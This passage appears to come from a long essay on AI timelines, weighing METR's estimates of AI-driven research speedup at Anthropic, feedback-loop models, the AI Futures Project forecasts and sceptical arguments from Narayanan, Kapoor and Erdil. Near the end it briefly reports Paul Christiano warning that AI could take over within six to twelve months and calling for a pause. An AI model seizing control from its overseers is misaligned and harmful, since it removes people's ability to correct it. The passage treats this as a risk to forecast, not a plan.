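3. **Ideas have since become harder to find.** After months of faster progress, Anthropic has used up more of the easy ideas, so keeping up the new pace takes more labor than reaching it did. Cotra raises her estimate to about 10x but stresses that it could be much higher or lower.

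Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have matched this by hiring, because extra employees would get in each other's way.

The growth model gives a similar result. With λ = 1.40, β = 1.01 and a = ½, making software progress 2.5 times as fast takes 3.7 times the labor at first. If software had been tripling every year, maintaining the faster pace takes about 12 times the labor after six months.

The arithmetic is sound, but the second assumption is doubtful because, as Tadepalli pointed out, experiment compute may have grown faster too. If it reached twice its old trend, the labor needed would halve, to about 6x in the example above. Cotra's 10x therefore depends on assuming that AI labor accounted for nearly all of the speedup, so it isn't independent evidence that it did.

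Cotra then argued that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Her third step gives a reason to doubt this. If labor has to keep multiplying just to maintain the new pace, research will speed up further only when each new model adds labor faster than ideas get harder to find.

### How close the loop is to sustaining itself

In late September, about six weeks before METR's assessment, Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) argued that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He expects AI to keep improving very quickly compared with almost any other technology, but doesn't expect an intelligence explosion. He also points out that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same.

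Naam based his estimate on the model by Cunningham and colleagues, who express the threshold in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Holding compute fixed, they multiply three quantities: the returns to research, the proportional gain in research effort from each additional point, and the number of points gained when software efficiency rises by a factor of e (about 2.7). The loop accelerates if the product is greater than 1. Cunningham and colleagues put the returns at about 1 and the points gained at 6.5, so each point has to raise research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%, for the loop to accelerate.

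One estimate of how close Anthropic was to the threshold compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's survey suggested that AI made its staff four times as productive over that range. If so, each point raised productivity by about 9%, which is below the threshold even though the survey figure is probably too high.

Their comparison is also generous because it measures a fourfold gain in labor against a threshold for total research effort. If labor has half the weight, research effort only doubled, and each point added about 4%. Cotra's tenfold uplift would raise this to about 7%, while Naam's estimate implies only 1.5% to 3%.

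All of these are well below 15%, but that threshold is uncertain too, because it is based on software efficiency tripling each year. If efficiency instead improved tenfold, which is Ho's best guess, the returns to research would be about twice as high and the threshold would fall to about 7%. Cotra's uplift would then put Anthropic almost exactly at the threshold. The estimates are also averages since early 2025, and the gain from each point has probably been rising, because a slightly better model helps researchers more once it can do real work. Naam's gap therefore looks too wide after METR's assessment, but under most combinations of these figures the loop still would not sustain itself.

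Davidson responded to the assessment by considering each part of the loop separately:

- **From better models to more labor:** this link is much stronger than he had thought. Research labor seems to have grown enormously while scores rose by about two years' worth of progress.
- **From more labor to more research effort:** this link is slightly stronger. Progress sped up without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the view that extra labor barely helps.
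- **From more effort to better models:** this link is a bit stronger, because some of the recent speedup probably came from AI progress becoming easier.

Anyone who doubts the first link needs another explanation for the acceleration. Davidson argues that they should therefore raise their estimate of the third link, unless hiring or experiment compute also grew faster.

On November 12, Davidson wrote that the evidence "rules out" the strong views on compute bottlenecks he had seen economists endorse. By November 18, he wrote only that it counts against the most extreme of them. The weaker wording is right. With an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights, software progress could never more than double in speed, whereas METR's central figures imply a speedup of about 2.4x. But those figures exclude an elasticity of 0.5 only if experiment compute stayed on trend.

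Davidson still thinks that compute could limit research to several times today's pace, or that new algorithms could depend on larger training runs. METR foresaw no obvious bottleneck for the coming year, but that is only weak evidence against either possibility. Davidson concludes that the feedback loop may or may not sustain itself.

Forecasters leaned toward a weaker feedback loop before any of this evidence existed. In August 2025, METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* asked 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records on other questions, whether AI progress would triple in speed for two years before 2029. The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. When told to assume that AI outperformed people on open-ended research projects lasting a month, both groups still put it at about 20%. The sample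 was very small, and a doubling at one company within fourteen months would probably have surprised many of the forecasters.

That doubling is still weak evidence of where the acceleration would end. Suppose AI has multiplied research labor by six. If labor and compute are weighted equally and λ is 1, software progress would be 2.4 times as fast with no cap, 2.3 times as fast with a cap of about 30x, and 2.0 times as fast with a cap of 4x. METR's measurements are far too imprecise to distinguish these cases, so the first clear sign of a bottleneck might come only when progress is already several times faster than it is today.

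## From measurements to forecast dates

To put a date on a milestone, a forecaster picks a quantity that rises as AI improves, then estimates its current level, how fast it is rising and what level it will have reached when the milestone arrives. The forecaster calculates the date from these estimates. People who agree about today's AI can still give dates decades apart, usually because they disagree about how far the quantity has to rise and whether the rise will speed up.

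### The curve behind the original forecast

*AI 2027* came with a model that extrapolated METR's time horizon to forecast when a superhuman coder would arrive. A superhuman coder is an AI that can do any coding task the best engineers at a leading company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. This is slightly harder to achieve than an Automated Coder (AC). The forecasters started from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes in early 2025, doubling in 4.5 months. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten years, while Nikola Jurkovic, who worked on the model with him, chose a month and a half.

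They gave about equal weight to two curves. On one, every doubling takes 4.5 months. On the other, each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, which gives:

time for n doublings = 4.5 months × (1 − 0.9^n) / 0.1

The total stays below 45 months however large n gets. The table uses METR's working month of 167 hours and leaves out any extra speedup from AI doing research.

| Horizon required | Doublings needed | Time with steady doubling | Time if each doubling is 10% shorter |
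|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years | 16 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 1 trillion years | 53 | 238 months | 45 months |

In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), a computational physicist who writes as titotal showed that, on the second curve, raising the requirement from ten years to a trillion years delays the superhuman coder by only eight months. When one reader reran the simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, the most likely arrival date was still the middle of 2026. A forecast that barely changes with how capable AI is today, or how capable it has to become, mostly reflects the assumed 10%. The forecasters had treated that number as exactly known, and titotal found little to justify it. The recent speedup in METR's data could equally have been a one-time change to a faster steady rate.

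The forecasters replied that December in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*. They had paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes, including a bug that had made their median nine months too early. These corrections, along with fixes suggested by another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few by the forecasters themselves, moved the median under Lifland's assumptions from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

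They defended the curve, however, and thought they should have given it more weight than the original 45%. An AI that outperforms people on tasks of every length has, by definition, an infinite horizon, which steady doubling never reaches. So if a finite amount of effective compute (training computation multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) is enough to build such an AI, its horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. They also argued that very long tasks draw on the same general skills, such as planning, so an agent that can handle a thousand-year task needs to learn little more to handle a two-thousand-year one.

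The argument from infinity is sound, but it doesn't establish when the speedup starts or how strong it is. The horizon could double at a steady rate until it reached several years and only then speed up, which would give dates close to those from the first curve. The reply therefore doesn't answer titotal's objection to a curve that accelerates from the first doubling.

### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 AI Futures Project replaced this model with the AI Futures Model, which has three stages. In the first, AI takes over coding. As effective compute grows, AI can do more of the coding tasks, researchers can run experiments sooner, and the resulting algorithms raise effective compute further. This stage ends with the Automated Coder (AC). In the second, AI's research taste improves until it exceeds that of the best people, which produces a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). The third stage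 is a feedback loop that could lead from there to superintelligence if it sustains itself.

The new model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point. It still used the time horizon to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder (AC) would need. One of its 33 parameters sets how much easier or harder each successive doubling of the horizon is, a question titotal had raised. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, changing this parameter alone could move the AC's forecast arrival from 2028 to 2049.

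By August 2026 the group agreed that this was a serious weakness, because nobody knew what horizon an AC would have or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Lifland and colleagues therefore added two other ways to forecast when an AC would arrive, one using company revenue and the other, which they preferred, using coding uplift.

### A date from three numbers

The uplift method has a simple version that anyone can check by hand. An uplift of 1x means that AI doesn't help at all, so the forecasters subtract 1 and assume that the remainder grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2x in August 2026, a doubling time of five months for (uplift − 1), and an uplift of 20x for an AC. The remainder has to grow from 1 to 19:

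log₂(19 / 1) ≈ 4.25 doublings

4.25 × 5 months ≈ 21 months

The AC arrives in May 2028, counting from mid-August 2026. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, it takes about 15 months and arrives in November 2027.

The shorter doubling time comes from Anthropic's staff surveys, in which reported coding uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. The uplift above 1x grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, so it doubled about every two months. But the later survey followed the arrival of Mythos Preview, which was well above Anthropic's usual trend. Lifland and colleagues corrected for this by using the date when a model that good would have been expected on the trend, which gave a doubling time of 3.5 months. Kokotajlo settled on five months, partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who both thought growth was slower.

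Staff probably overestimate how much AI helps them, but that need not affect the doubling time. If they always report twice the true gain, both survey figures are too high by the same proportion and the growth between them is unchanged. It does affect the starting point, which matters a great deal:

| Coding uplift in August 2026 | AC if the remainder doubles every 5 months | AC if it doubles every 3.5 months |
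|---|---|---|
| 1.04x | Spring 2030 | March 2029 |
| 2x | May 2028 | November 2027 |
| 4x | September 2027 | May 2027 |

The 1.04x figure is the low end of the range METR found in its follow-up trial, and Kokotajlo treated it as roughly the lowest plausible value. The 4x figure is from Anthropic's survey. The uplift required for an AC matters much less, since raising it from 20x to 32x, the full model's median, adds less than four months at the slower rate.

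That is an advantage over the time horizon, where forecasters disagreed about the requirement by a factor of 80. But a doubling time based on two surveys at one company could easily change before the AC arrives. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, suspected that the trend might slow if agents' reasoning and alignment improved more slowly than their technical skill. An engineer who has to check everything an agent does can't get 20 times as much done, however fast the agent writes code.

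The revenue method extends the past relationship between the leading company's revenue and scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Forecasters then guess how much a company with an AC would earn. Revenue has so far grown about tenfold for every 15 points, which is roughly a year's progress. The forecasters expected revenue growth to slow, and their median estimate of the current rate was five- to sevenfold a year. Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date, and became slightly more confident in it. He had chosen the inputs before seeing the results, which makes the agreement better evidence. But he had guessed all of them himself, and all three methods rely on the same estimates of effective compute growth, so an error in those estimates would shift all three dates together.

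### How the forecasts moved in a year

The group's forecasts for the three milestones changed as follows. Where two dates appear, Kokotajlo's comes first and Lifland's second.

| Forecast | AC | SAR | TED-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029; early 2032 | — | End of 2030; start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028; mid-2030 | — | About 1.5 years sooner |
| August 2026 | November 2027; January 2030 | 50% before 2029 (Kokotajlo) | Slightly sooner |
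| November 2026 | No later than the SAR | Likely in 2027 (all authors) | 35–65% before 2028 |

In April, AI Futures Project attributed the change mainly to coding agents. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to four. Impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, he also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an AC would need from three years to one. At four months per doubling, that second change alone makes the forecast date about six months earlier. It came from a new judgment about what the job requires, not from METR's measurements.

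The August medians had very wide ranges. Kokotajlo gave the AC a 10% chance of arriving by January 2027 and a 90% chance by April 2030. Lifland's range was June 2027 to October 2070. Halstead's was January 2027 to January 2050, with a median of January 2029.

The forecasts changed most in November. In August, Lifland's median for the AC, the easiest of the milestones, had been January 2030. By November, he and his colleagues all thought the harder SAR would probably arrive in 2027. Scott Alexander's *Introducing AI 2027*, published on Astral Codex Ten when *AI 2027* came out, had described it as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario, so the forecasters now expected what had been considered an unusually fast outcome.

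Lifland and colleagues reached the new date by several routes:

| Method | SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend recent growth in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the labor uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
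| Keep only AI Futures Model runs with a 1.7x speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The first three leave out further acceleration from automation, so they could be too slow. But staff reports may exaggerate uplift, and research taste is hard to measure. In August, Halstead mentioned unpublished, preliminary results in which Claude Opus 5 had about as much research taste as human experts, but only on tasks with checkable answers.

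The last method gives the earliest date. The AI Futures Model runs many simulations with different parameter values. The group discarded those that didn't match METR's estimates for November and looked at when a SAR arrived in the rest. In the typical remaining run, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher by September. When the group also required a 1.2x speedup in May, the remaining runs accelerated less steeply and the SAR came later.

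### Why the August model missed the acceleration

Lifland and colleagues tried to work out why their August model had given less than a 4% chance of a 1.7x speedup by November, but they came to no strong conclusion.

If coding uplift started at 2x and the part above 1x doubled every five months, it would have reached about 2.5x by early November. If AI had sped up all research work by that much, software progress would be about 1.65 times as fast under Greenblatt's formula, and the overall pace about 1.3 times as fast. That assumption is generous because coding is only part of research work. An overall pace of 1.7x would take nearly five times the labor.

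The August estimate of uplift may have been too low, or uplift may have grown much faster than expected. If the estimate was too low and the part of uplift above 1x keeps doubling every five months, uplift goes from about 5x in November to 20x in October 2027. If uplift really rose from 2x to 5x in under three months, that part was doubling every six weeks, and at that rate uplift reaches 20x in February 2027. The first explanation is more likely, because Anthropic's private estimate in August already put AI's effect on its overall pace just below 2x. Much of the unexpected growth would then have happened by the summer, which is less alarming than a sudden surge in the autumn.

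METR's figures may also be too high. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, cites METR's own caution that the public evidence for the 1.7x figure is much weaker than the evidence for faster growth in benchmark scores. If progress is only 1.3 times as fast as before, the low end of what METR would have found unsurprising, then AI's contribution is about 1.24x and the August model was close to correct.

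This makes it hard to rely much on the filtered result of February 2027. If the August model was trustworthy, the very low odds it gave were a reason to suspect that METR's rough estimate was too high and to assume a smaller speedup. If the model wasn't trustworthy, discarding more than 96% of its runs doesn't fix it, because the remaining runs share its structural flaws. The straight-line extrapolations depend less on that structure and put the SAR between July 2027 and mid-2028.

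A good model can still miss, and a forecaster whose 4% events never happen is probably too cautious. But the group's medians moved years later during 2025 and years earlier during 2026, so a change of a year or two in the next update wouldn't be surprising. The ranges have held up better than the medians. A SAR in 2027 would fall inside all three August ranges for the AC, though near the early end of Lifland's.

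### METR's eight-parameter model

In February 2026 Thomas Kwa of METR wrote a much simpler model in about 15 hours, with deliberately conservative assumptions. It has two equations:

growth rate of S = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(−β)

f / (1 − f) = (C × S / E)^v

S is the efficiency of software, L human labor, C compute, and f the fraction of AI research that AI can do. E is the effective compute at which AI can do half of that research. People work only on what AI can't do, so when f is 0.9, they get through the remaining tenth of the tasks ten times as fast. The exponents α and ζ set how much labor and compute matter, and β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. A larger v means automation spreads faster as AI improves.

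In this model, AI never does quite all of the research, and the horizon plays no part, so nothing can grow to infinity. The model also doesn't treat research taste as a separate skill. Even so, the automated share of research, f, passes 99% in 2032 in the median run, and by 2035 research output is 300 to 3,000 times higher. Kwa thought any reasonable model would put superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalled or people deliberately slowed it. To get a later date, he had to assume both that automation spreads slowly and that ideas quickly get harder to find.

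This is a useful check because it shows that forecasting very powerful AI in the early 2030s doesn't depend on the curve titotal criticized. But it is poor evidence against the November forecasts, because Kwa assumed that AI's uplift in January 2026 was at most 2x and that the exponent on labor was at most 0.35. With the fastest values he allowed, uplift reaches about 5x by November, but that raises the overall pace only about 1.4-fold. METR's later findings at Anthropic therefore fit his model even worse than they fit the AI Futures Model.

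Those findings give the model a new starting point, since an uplift of 5x means that f is 80%. At the growth rates Kwa assumed for early 2026, f then reaches 99% between autumn 2028 and early 2032, depending on v. Further acceleration would bring that date forward, and slower growth in compute would delay it.

### Other forecasters

Forecasters outside this small circle of modelers have mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters had underestimated it the most and AI experts somewhat less, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Progress that the leaders expected in six months generally took six to 18 months. But underestimating progress over 18 months doesn't show that someone's longer-range forecasts are also too slow, particularly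 if the last few occupations prove much harder to automate than the first.

Tadepalli makes a similar point about the group's 35–65% for TED-AI. People who expect TED-AI to take a long time mostly argue about the step after AI research is automated, when a SAR has to learn work in fields where data are scarce and success is hard to judge. METR gathered no evidence about that step, so the November update supports an early SAR more strongly than an early TED-AI.

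Alexander is very unsure about what happens after human-level AI. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, he estimates how long it would take to get from there to an AI that could fit a century of technological progress into a year, given its own laboratories and factories. He gives a 25% chance that it takes less than two years, a 50% chance that it takes less than ten and a 75% chance that it takes less than fifty.

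In November, other prominent people moved toward earlier dates. According to Mowshowitz, Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, predicted very rapid progress and said AI could take over within six to 12 months. Christiano was describing a risk, not his median date, and called for a pause until alignment and security are much better. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Without a slowdown, Mowshowitz would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to a SAR existed by the end of 2028.

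Most of these forecasts followed the same METR assessment, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmations. If METR's central estimate is too high, they are probably all too early. Mowshowitz thinks many people were correcting an old mistake, since the companies had been describing this acceleration for months.

### Forecasts that assume nobody slows down

Since August, AI Futures Project has forecast what will happen if AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Before then, its documentation implied that the dates allowed for possible slowdowns, but some of the forecasters had been assuming there would be none. Comparisons between the August dates and earlier ones are slightly unreliable because some forecasters may have changed their assumptions about slowdowns as well as their estimates.

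The November forecasts likewise assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. Suppose someone gives a SAR a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 on that assumption, but also sees a 30% chance of a slowdown long enough to push it into 2028 or later. Their overall chance of a SAR in 2027 is 42%. Even someone certain of a slowdown could accept the group's forecast without contradiction. Using the forecast as evidence that developers will race would be circular, because it assumes they won't deliberately slow down. Lifland and colleagues want a slowdown, and they published the forecast together with a call for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement.

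Whether it will fail is a political question, and forecasters have a weaker record on political questions than on technical ones. Nardo (2026) points out in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that most of the technical predictions in Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario held up, while most of the political, geopolitical and cultural ones didn't. The methods that worked for capabilities, mainly extending straight lines on logarithmic charts, often don't apply to political change.

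## Reasons to expect slower progress

Many people who expect slower progress now accept that AI will do much of the work of AI research, but they disagree with forecasters of short timelines about what would follow. Skill at AI research may not carry over to law or medicine. Hospitals and factories may take decades to reorganize around a new technology, and economic growth depends on machines and experience as well as intelligence. A shortage of chips for experiments could also slow AI research, but the other objections would hold even without one.

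Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, sympathizes with this kind of skepticism but finds none of the arguments for it decisive. He thinks even the best ones count only against the speed and scale of the predicted changes, not their direction.

### From AI research to other fields

People with long timelines usually reject the idea that a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would bring Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) sooner, because they expect AI to run short of data in other fields. The AI Futures Model treats the step from SAR to TED-AI as more AI research, which faster research would shorten. Mowshowitz similarly argues that a company with a SAR would use it to build better AIs and would quickly have a TED-AI. As Tadepalli pointed out, METR's assessment doesn't cover this step.

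The assessment should still change their forecasts somewhat, because an early TED-AI is more likely if a SAR comes early. Suppose someone thinks that a SAR arriving in 2027 would have a 30% chance of leading to a TED-AI before 2028. If METR's findings raise that person's estimate of the chance of a SAR in 2027 from 20% to 60%, their estimate for both happening rises from 6% to 18%, which is still well below the 35–65% that Lifland and colleagues give.

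A lack of data could slow progress because reinforcement learning needs many attempts and a reliable way to score them. An AI researcher can change a training recipe, see the result on a small model within hours and try again. A lawyer who drafts a merger agreement may not learn for years, if ever, that a clause was a mistake, and the firm will probably keep the mistake private.

ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, quotes a stronger version of this argument from Tom Reed, who expects that in most fields other than coding, the data needed for superintelligence will come only from using AI throughout the economy. AI would then have to work in law firms and hospitals before it could master what they do, and it would learn no faster than they produced results.

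In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) predicts that models will be superhuman within a few years at the engineering needed to run large clusters of chips. This would make experiments far easier, but he doesn't think it would make the models dramatically different in nature.

One reply is that TED-AI only has to match the best human experts, who work with the same scarce data. A good merger lawyer has read a great deal but may have worked on only a few dozen large deals. Today's models need many more examples than people do, and a large automated workforce could try to reduce that need. If it succeeded, the improvement would help in every field. But nobody knows how hard this is, and much of what experts learn on the job isn't written down.

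A SAR would also have to match the best human researchers at choosing research directions, which depends partly on judgment that is slow and difficult to check. An AI that met the definition would therefore already have learned this kind of judgment in one field. How much we can infer from that depends on how much judgment AI research requires.

Dwarkesh Patel (2026) argues in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI companies mainly care whether a new method trains a better model, not whether anyone can explain why it does. He thinks progress comes from great persistence and from connecting ideas in neighboring fields, which AI already does well. His friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks someone could have invented the Transformer two years earlier, since many researchers already knew about attention, its central idea.

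This is a good argument for an early SAR, but it weakens the case that a TED-AI would soon follow. If AI research is easy to automate because its results are easy to score, then automating it is little evidence that AI can master fields whose results are not easy to score. Patel nevertheless expects automated researchers to make so much progress in a single year that AI matches the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in 2026, he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away.

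ronbodkin built a model, with help from Anthropic's Fable 5.2, that puts dates on the disagreement. It divides research taste into two skills. One is judging whether a result from a small experiment will hold in a large one, which a company can check by running the large one. The other is judging whether a higher score reflects anything of real value, which is much harder to check. If the second skill improves only a sixth as fast as the first, TED-AI arrives in February 2029. If both improve equally fast, it arrives in June 2027.

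A delay of 20 months is surprisingly short for such a large handicap. This is because the model assumes that even the slower skill improves faster when AI research speeds up. If Reed is right, that skill's improvement would depend instead on how quickly businesses gained experience with AI, which automated researchers could do little to speed up. The delay could then be many years, so the result doesn't refute his version of the objection.

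### Mathematics and open-ended research

Williams recounts that superforecasters in a 2022 forecasting tournament gave AI a 2.3% chance of achieving a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI achieved one in July 2025. In 2026, an OpenAI model solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours, and a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis. These results show that AI can outdo the best people in a demanding field other than programming.

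AI's successes in mathematics are weaker evidence about law or management, because a computer can check a proof. People who think AI learns fastest where answers are easy to check would have expected mathematics to be among the first fields where it excelled. Patel quotes Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that current systems can ask powerful questions or find profound new areas of mathematics. Patel responds that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to do either. That shows how far AI can get in mathematics without those abilities, but not whether it needs them in other fields.

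Open-ended work is a better test of agents, and the early results are poor. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a trial in which frontier agents carried out open-ended AI research and wrote papers about it, which expert reviewers unambiguously rejected. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) sums up the early evidence from Epoch AI's InnovationEval test as "No". METR's staff also found no use for the tests that agents designed.

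All three results concern AI research, so they are evidence against a very early SAR but are less relevant to whether its skills would carry over to other fields. No comparable test has yet shown what happens after AI masters the open-ended parts of one profession.

Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on work that is easy to verify and on open-ended work. People with much shorter timelines also see a gap. In his Redwood Research post in the spring, Greenblatt expected agents to have time horizons of years to decades on easily checked software tasks by the end of 2026. Yet he put the chance of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 at just under 30%, up from about 15%. The gap can also grow while agents improve quickly at both kinds of work, making both easier to automate. For example, they might improve tenfold at easily checked work and threefold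 at everything else.

Progress in robotics is a poor measure of progress toward TED-AI, because that milestone covers only mental work. A system could reach it with better surgical judgment than any human surgeon and still be unable to perform an operation. However, physical skill matters a great deal to how quickly AI could change the economy.

### How organizations limit the speed of change

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor set out the best-known case for slow effects in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can control, and that people and institutions will largely set the pace at which it changes society. The term doesn't imply that AI is unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

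Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish inventing new AI methods from developing useful products and from people choosing to adopt them. A new model can appear in months, but a hospital then needs a product that fits its records and legal duties, and its doctors have to learn when to trust it. Because each step can only happen so fast, Narayanan and Kapoor expect transformative effects to take decades.

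Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. Kapoor and colleagues also ask whether simulation could replace some of the testing and whether regulators could work differently, so even on their account, the speed limits can change.

Software development offers some evidence about how firmly such limits hold. In a September 2026 note, Narayanan wrote that AI now writes practically all the code at many companies, but that these companies still need their engineers, contrary to what people had expected a year earlier. They release software only moderately faster, and it isn't clear how much their users have gained. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) relays an *Ars Technica* report of a study that similarly found that human review used up the time coding agents saved.

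Narayanan expects companies to keep automating any work they understand well enough to specify as a task. People will still do the work between tasks, such as noticing that two departments want incompatible things, and he thinks this will limit how much faster the whole organization can go. He therefore predicts that automating every task in most office jobs would not produce a sudden speedup.

Limits of this kind on the speed of adoption are weakest inside AI companies, where staff know the technology, internal tools need no outside approval, and the people who find a fault can often fix it. Patel cites Anthropic's own figures showing that Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research work by August, up from less than 1% in February. At OpenAI, the 10% of researchers who used AI most increased their use of internal coding agents from about $1,000 a day to more than $7,000 over the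 summer. Adoption at these companies took months, and the scenarios don't require it to be fast anywhere else until AI research has been automated.

Narayanan warns against assuming that handing tasks to AI agents means automating a whole process, or that automating a process means faster progress. METR's later assessment weakens the second warning, at least for Anthropic.

METR measured progress with benchmarks, but Narayanan doubts that anyone can measure true scientific progress while it is happening. He points to what he calls the production-progress paradox, in which individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures. AI could make this worse if everyone consults the same few models and ends up with the same ideas. It may be too early to see the paradox in AI companies. It probably applies less strongly to them, because they can tell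 whether a new model is more useful much sooner than most scientists can tell whether a theory is right.

### What the normal-technology camp now concedes

In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor rejected fast-takeoff scenarios and considered the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent. They therefore saw no need to look beyond a world in which AI was far more advanced but people remained in charge.

Their position has shifted since then. In a July talk to a machine-learning conference, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said the framework was correct "unless and until" a discontinuity occurred, such as recursive self-improvement. In November, Kapoor and colleagues said they expected capabilities to keep improving quickly. They were starting a research organization, STABL, partly to measure progress toward recursive self-improvement and give early warning of its effects.

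The condition in Narayanan's July talk matters because the short-timeline scenarios predict recursive self-improvement. Anyone who accepts the condition can't use the framework to doubt those scenarios. They need a separate argument that self-improvement won't happen or would change less than people fear.

Narayanan argues that even successful AI self-improvement need not lead to superintelligence, because the main bottlenecks lie outside the lab, and that no milestone inside a company would suddenly put everyone out of work. Kapoor and colleagues think that many AI executives, and surprisingly some of the industry's strongest critics, ignore such bottlenecks because they assume a superintelligence would remove them.

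Competition could probably remove some obstacles to AI adoption. A new company run largely by AI wouldn't have to wait for an old one to change its habits. But a trial that follows patients for five years takes five years, however capable the people or machines running it are, unless someone finds a reliable substitute. The normal-technology position is most convincing where results take time to observe, and least convincing where the obstacle is a habit that a competitor could do without.

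### The economic case for decades

In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), Ege Erdil gave a median of about 20 years for the full automation of remote work and a 30% chance that it happens within ten. Erdil was a researcher at Epoch AI. In its *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, he and his colleague Matthew Barnett described themselves as roughly the slow and fast ends of opinion, respectively.

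His argument starts with the wages for jobs that people can do from home, which total about $7.4 trillion a year in the United States and, by his estimate, about $20 trillion worldwide. He takes this as the revenue that AI would bring in if it did all of that work, then asks when the revenue of Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, would reach that level.

| Assumption about Nvidia's revenue | Time until AI does all remote work |
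|---|---|
| It keeps growing at the same percentage rate | 7–8 years |
| Its growth rate falls by about 30% with each doubling | Multiple decades |
| It keeps rising by the same dollar amount | Centuries |

Erdil considers the middle assumption the most plausible. Seven doublings would take seven years if each took a year, but 26 years if the first took a year and growth then slowed by 30% with each doubling. He cites the internet industry as a precedent. Its revenue doubled every year on average in the 1990s but, after inflation, has doubled at most twice since 2000.

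He also compares computers with brains. He assumes that a human brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 operations a second, and that AI will at first need at least as much computing power as the people it replaces. If chip prices keep falling on trend, spending $10 trillion a year would buy about ten times the computing power of all human brains in 20 years. At the end of 2024, Nvidia's data-center chips worldwide had a combined capacity of about 4 × 10^21 operations a second.

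Erdil doubts that AI's speed at narrow tasks will carry over to the rest of the economy. AI's speed advantage varies by task, which is a case of Moravec's paradox, the observation that some things that are hard for people are easy for computers, and the reverse. People did not evolve to do long division, so computers can be billions of times faster at arithmetic. Erdil estimates that they were only about a thousand times faster at translation, and less than ten times faster at multi-step research tasks.

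On these figures, automating all remote work would take a great deal of physical investment, but automating AI research would not. The chips of late 2024 already matched the computing power of about four million brains, far more than the number of people who work on frontier AI. Erdil replies that a researcher's job involves so much messy detail that automating it won't be much easier than automating remote work in general. He also expects research to run short of data and computing power for experiments.

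The evidence from 2026 counts against the first part of that reply, since AI already leads a large share of research tasks at Anthropic. But the open-ended parts of the job remain, and they may be as hard as Erdil expects. He called his own arguments against a software-driven explosion "not very strong" and gave a tenfold acceleration of algorithmic progress about a 10% chance over the next decade. A doubling of the overall pace at one company is far smaller, so it doesn't refute him. His estimate leaves out AIs that think much better than any person. Such AIs might learn more from the same experiments.

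Erdil doesn't appear to have published a revised date. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that revenue at the leading AI company has so far grown five- to sevenfold a year, faster than Erdil's middle assumption would suggest. However, AI Forecast Ledger relays an October *TechCrunch* report that OpenAI's revenue was $20 billion below earlier projections. Neither figure is for Nvidia. Erdil said he would be surprised if the industry's revenue kept doubling every year for eight years, and less than two of those years have passed.

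He still thinks a large economic acceleration is quite plausible once AI has automated much of the economy and can help build more chips and machines. It would come later because growth needs all of these together. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* gives his median date for American growth to exceed 5% a year as around 2055 to 2060.

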